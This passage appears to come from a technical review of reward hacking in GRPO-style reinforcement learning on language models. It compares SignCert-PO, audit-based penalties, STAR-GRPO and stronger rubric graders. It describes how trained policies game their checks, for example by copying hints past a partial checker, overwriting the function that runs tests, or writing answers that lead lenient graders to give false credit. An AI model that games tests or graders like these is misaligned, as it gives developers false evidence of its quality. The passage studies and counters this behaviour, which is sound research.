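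The policy's win rate was 15.7% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it was:

| Group size | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.2% | 54.7% |
| 8 | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 23.2% | 57.4% |

The batch size was constant, so larger groups meant fewer prompts per update. Group size made no clear difference to Dr. GRPO. The figures for groups of eight are averages of three runs, whose standard deviation of 5.4 points is about as large as the biggest gap in the column. Going from groups of 4 to groups of 16 should roughly halve the share of wrong signs that sampling causes. If those errors had driven the hacking, larger groups should have done clearly better.

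This is still a small test, with one billion-parameter model, one task, single runs at G = 4 and G = 16, and no groups of two. It also compares only final win rates. With groups of eight, Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% during training before it fell to 21.0%. Another group size might have delayed the fall or raised the peak without changing the final win rate.

### Sign errors that grow during training

Ono and colleagues also tracked how often the proxy's and the gold model's advantages differed in sign. These disagreements became more common during training under Dr. GRPO and stayed substantially rarer under SignCert-PO. If both models score the same group, the sampling error affects both baselines, so the disagreements are mostly sign errors from grading.

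Wrong signs were common. The proxy's accuracy at ranking pairs of the policy's own summaries averaged 52.9% over training with Dr. GRPO and 62.8% with SignCert-PO. For normally distributed scores, this implies that about 47% and 37% of the signs within a group were wrong, far more than small groups alone would produce.

The growth in sign errors may be a result of hacking as well as a cause. Once all the policy's summaries use the same trick, there is little difference in real quality for the proxy to detect. After Dr. GRPO training, one summary was a string of fragments separated by slashes. The gold model scored it at −8.56, compared with −0.44 for the human summary.

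It is also unclear why the reweighting works. A simpler variant, which ignores the features and subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage, reached a win rate of 54.3%, so most of the gain does not depend on finding responses with unusual features. If the advantages are normally distributed, a subtraction that reverses the smallest 40% weakens the overall effect of the proxy reward by about 42%, which is like raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.017. This is unlikely to explain the gain by itself, because the Dr. GRPO runs tried coefficients up to 0.2 and kept the best. The method may work by restraining updates in groups with nearly equal scores, where most of the advantages are small enough to be reversed.

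SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. The benefit also varied between models. On the same task with Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO scored 66.0% and Dr. GRPO 66.9%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the same model started at 37.8% and ended at 26.9% with Dr. GRPO and 48.6% with SignCert-PO. Every method's settings were chosen using the gold model's win rate, which a developer would not normally have.

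Better rewards helped about as much as the reweighting did. Training the proxy on five times as much preference data raised Dr. GRPO's win rate with Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 63.3%, and periodically retraining the proxy on the policy's latest summaries raised it to 57.6%. Both changes improved the rewards without changing the baseline, though each result comes from a single run. With twenty times the data, Dr. GRPO reached 64.1%, while SignCert-PO reached at most 56.1% across six settings, so reweighting out of distrust for the proxy can also do harm.

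### Other experiments that vary group size

In *MO-GRPO* (2025), larger groups made reward hacking worse. The policy learned to translate English to Japanese with two rewards, one for readability and one for translation quality measured by BLEURT, a learned metric.

| Group size | Readability, GRPO | Quality, GRPO | Readability, MO-GRPO | Quality, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
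| 4 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With GRPO, larger groups increased readability but reduced quality. Advantages with the wrong sign in small groups would produce the opposite pattern. More likely, the readability reward dominated the sum of the readability and quality rewards, and larger groups optimised that sum more effectively.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, and its results barely changed with group size. A version that rescaled the rewards by fixed constants did not show hacking either, so *MO-GRPO* attributes the improvement to a sensible reward scale rather than to normalising within groups. The fall in quality is small, and both measures were part of the training reward, so the experiment shows one objective improving at the expense of another and does not test against an independent true reward.

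Lian's DAPO run with groups of two and no KL penalty is weak evidence in the other direction, because it produced noticeably shorter responses than larger groups. But that run's accuracy was poor, so it looks more like unstable training than reward hacking.

### Hacking without baseline errors

Reward hacking also occurs without sampling error. Ono and colleagues simulated a policy with eight possible responses, two of which had the highest proxy scores but below-average true reward. They calculated the average update exactly instead of sampling responses. The policy still settled on those two responses, and its true reward collapsed.

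Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the same situation more generally. Their checker, or verifier, accepts all correct answers and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks, and let s_C, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities that the policy writes a correct answer, a hack or a rejected answer. With exact updates, q grows whenever

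(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_C‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to how often the checker accepts them. Neither term contains the group size or the baseline.

In the simplest case, the policy has a separate parameter for each of the three kinds of answer. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the ratio of hacks to correct answers rises exactly when hacks make up more than half of accepted answers. Hacks and correct answers have the same advantage, but training reinforces the more common kind more often.

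When different answers share parameters, a minority of hacks can also take over. In one set of simulations, correctness fell from the start when hacks made up 50% of accepted answers. At 30% it rose first and then fell, and at 10% it rose throughout the period shown.

Moya and colleagues then tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the checker compared only the last pair with the correct answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so a model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model had practised on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers. GRPO then trained it on only 320 responses, in groups of eight and without a KL penalty:

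| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepts | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks | 39.1% | 97.2% |

The figures after training are averages over five runs, and in every run acceptance rose while correctness fell. Since the rewards were only 0 and 1, no advantage could have the wrong sign relative to the checker's average verdict. The whole failure came from the reward, which did not distinguish a copied hint from a solution. But the task made copying easy, and hacks were already 56% of accepted answers at the start. A second starting mixture gave the same pattern, but hacks were the majority there too. The runs therefore do not show what happens to a language model that starts with mostly honest successes.

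The analysis also shows a limit on what any baseline can do. With the same checker, the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients from training can have the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks. No method that uses only this record can reliably tell the two cases apart. Moya and colleagues prove that such a method also cannot guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. A larger group or a better critic has the same limit, because both use only the checker's rewards.

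The proof applies to guarantees that hold no matter which accepted answers are wrong. A method can still work in practice if it correctly assumes where errors occur, as SignCert-PO may do by treating fragile signs as unreliable.

### Auditing accepted answers

A reliable but resource-intensive check on some of the accepted answers adds the missing information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used such audits to estimate which change in the parameters makes hacks more likely. After removing the part that would also lower the acceptance rate, they subtracted this direction from the update. The method corrects the gradient without changing the reward or GRPO's baseline. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, about 72 answers per run. Without the adjustment for the acceptance rate, early progress was slower but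 final correctness was 98.4% and 96.1%, so the improvement came from the audits.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, instead changed the rewards of the hacks they caught. In their main setting, Qwen3-4B generated responses to programming problems in groups of 16. A response could pass by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests. Passing earned 3.5, and failing with valid code earned 0.5. To catch hacks, they used a resource-intensive check, the problem's real test suite. All runs began with a policy that hacked on about 24% of attempts.

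They compared two rewards for a caught hack: 0.5, the same as for any other wrong answer, and −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as the reward for a pass is above it. Suppose a group contains four hacks and twelve failures, and the audit catches all four hacks. With a reward of 0.5 for caught hacks, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect. With −2.5, every advantage is the exact opposite of what it would have been if the audit had missed all four, so the group discourages hacking.

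Which answers were audited mattered as much. The table gives the share of hacks in the last ten of 40 training steps. Ranges cover three runs, and each row with eight groups comes from a single run.

| Answers audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third of passing answers, chosen singly at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third of passing answers, in random groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
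| A third of passing answers, in the groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | Near zero |
| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42% |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All passing answers | 0.5 | 1–21% |

Random audits may have failed because they caught too few hacks. If an audit catches a third of hacks and gives them a reward of −2.5, a hack still receives about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. In a group without correct answers, audits must catch more than half of the hacks before hacking earns less on average than failing honestly.

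Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first works better because normalised advantages are largest there. In a group of 16, a lone pass has an advantage of +3.75, whereas if twelve responses pass, each has +0.56. The same effect makes GRPO reinforce rare exploits more strongly in larger groups. These audits also found more hacks per check early on, at 55 to 63% compared with 44 to 46% for random groups. As hacking disappeared, fewer answers passed and needed auditing, so the method used about half as many checks in total.

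Some hacking remained even when every pass was audited and responses that passed without solving the problem got only the failure reward. This was probably because some responses solved the problem and also overwrote the tests. They kept the full reward, so training continued to reinforce the overwriting. The same effect had already been seen in the benchmark from which Li and colleagues took the environment. Experiments for that benchmark compared two ways of handling responses flagged by a monitor. Penalties change the reward, while screening drops the flagged responses from the update and so changes the weighting. Much like the failure reward, dropping a hack removes the push towards it but does not create a push away from it.

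Li and colleagues also tested whether the average push on hacks predicts the course of training. They calculated it for each auditing scheme on about 1,000 prompts before the run began, as they had for the exploit rate of 1%. Its sign correctly predicted whether hacking would die out or persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered predictions in advance. The size of the push was less informative, since one scheme with a more strongly negative push ended with more hacking than a scheme with a weaker negative push. Li and colleagues did not compare the predictions with those of a simpler rule.

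Unlike bias, noise did not bring hacking back, but it did lower accuracy. In a second environment, Countdown-Code, two schemes audited at random and enlarged each correction so that the average update matched that of a full audit. Hacking fell to about 2% or less, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than under a scheme that audited the groups with the fewest passes first. A full audit came within about two points of that scheme's accuracy. The noise came from the choice of audits, not from the baseline, but the results fit the view that random errors slow or damage learning while consistent errors in the wrong direction produce hacking.

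Enlarged corrections can also fail when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The division limits the effect of any extreme reward and gives every other response nearly the same positive advantage, including hacks the audit missed. In a group of four hacks and four failures, the average push on hacks was −0.47 with a full audit and +0.02 with enlarged random corrections. In a single training run with this combination, 19% of responses late in training were still hacks.

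### Putting reliability into the baseline

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how the baseline is calculated. The method gets two scores for each response and gives the response a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the training score rises above the second score. It uses these weights to calculate the group's baseline, then multiplies the resulting advantages by them as well.

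Both steps are necessary in principle. Suppose a group contains seven responses with a score of 0 and one with a wrongly inflated score. GRPO gives the inflated response an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. Multiplying only the suspicious advantage by a weight of 0.1 reduces it to +0.26, but the other seven still get −0.38 because of the suspicious score. With STAR-GRPO, the advantage is at most 0.1 in absolute value for the inflated response and at most 0.014 for each of the others.

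One of the two experiments provides little evidence about the baseline. A flawed connection passed the policy's token numbers directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary. GRPO raised the score from −1.9 to 9.6, and its responses grew to the maximum length. STAR-GRPO avoided this, but in this experiment it trained on the score of the properly decoded text, and its average reliability weight never fell below 0.98, so the better reward probably explains most of the difference.

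The other experiment kept the reward the same. Qwen3-4B answered medical questions in groups of 16, and GPT-4o-mini produced the proxy score by grading the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite produced the second score by judging the answers without the rubric. A proxy score up to 0.16 above the second score kept its full weight, while a gap of 0.3 reduced the weight to 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided an independent evaluation that was not used in training.

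| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training grader | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Credited criteria that the judge rejected | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO scored slightly lower on the proxy and higher with the independent judge, as expected of a method that reduces reward hacking. But the new baseline worked because it used information from a second grader, so the gain is not evidence that a more accurate estimate of the policy's average proxy reward reduces hacking. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the baseline from that of the smaller advantages, and an earlier GRPO checkpoint with the same proxy score might have scored as well with the judge.

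### Better graders and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. They changed only the grader and kept the settings identical in all four main runs. Before training, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

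Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader credited for the first time since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected, weighted by the importance of the criteria.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

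Most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training with the weaker grader was therefore false credit. This policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under the weaker grader. Each configuration was run only once, but the contrast between graders appears in both subjects, and the baseline and group size stayed the same.

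Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it merely implied the required statement, or when it covered the right topic without making the right claim. The policy could therefore learn to write answers that led the graders to make these mistakes.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign that does not need the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely those answers would have been without it. This gap closes as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, it tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it stopped closing around the time those scores peaked. The weaker grader's score kept rising, so it gave no sign that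 training should stop.

A stronger grader did not completely solve the problem, because the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

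Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only about 9%. During training, the share of satisfied presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and a run with reweighted criteria would test the explanation better.
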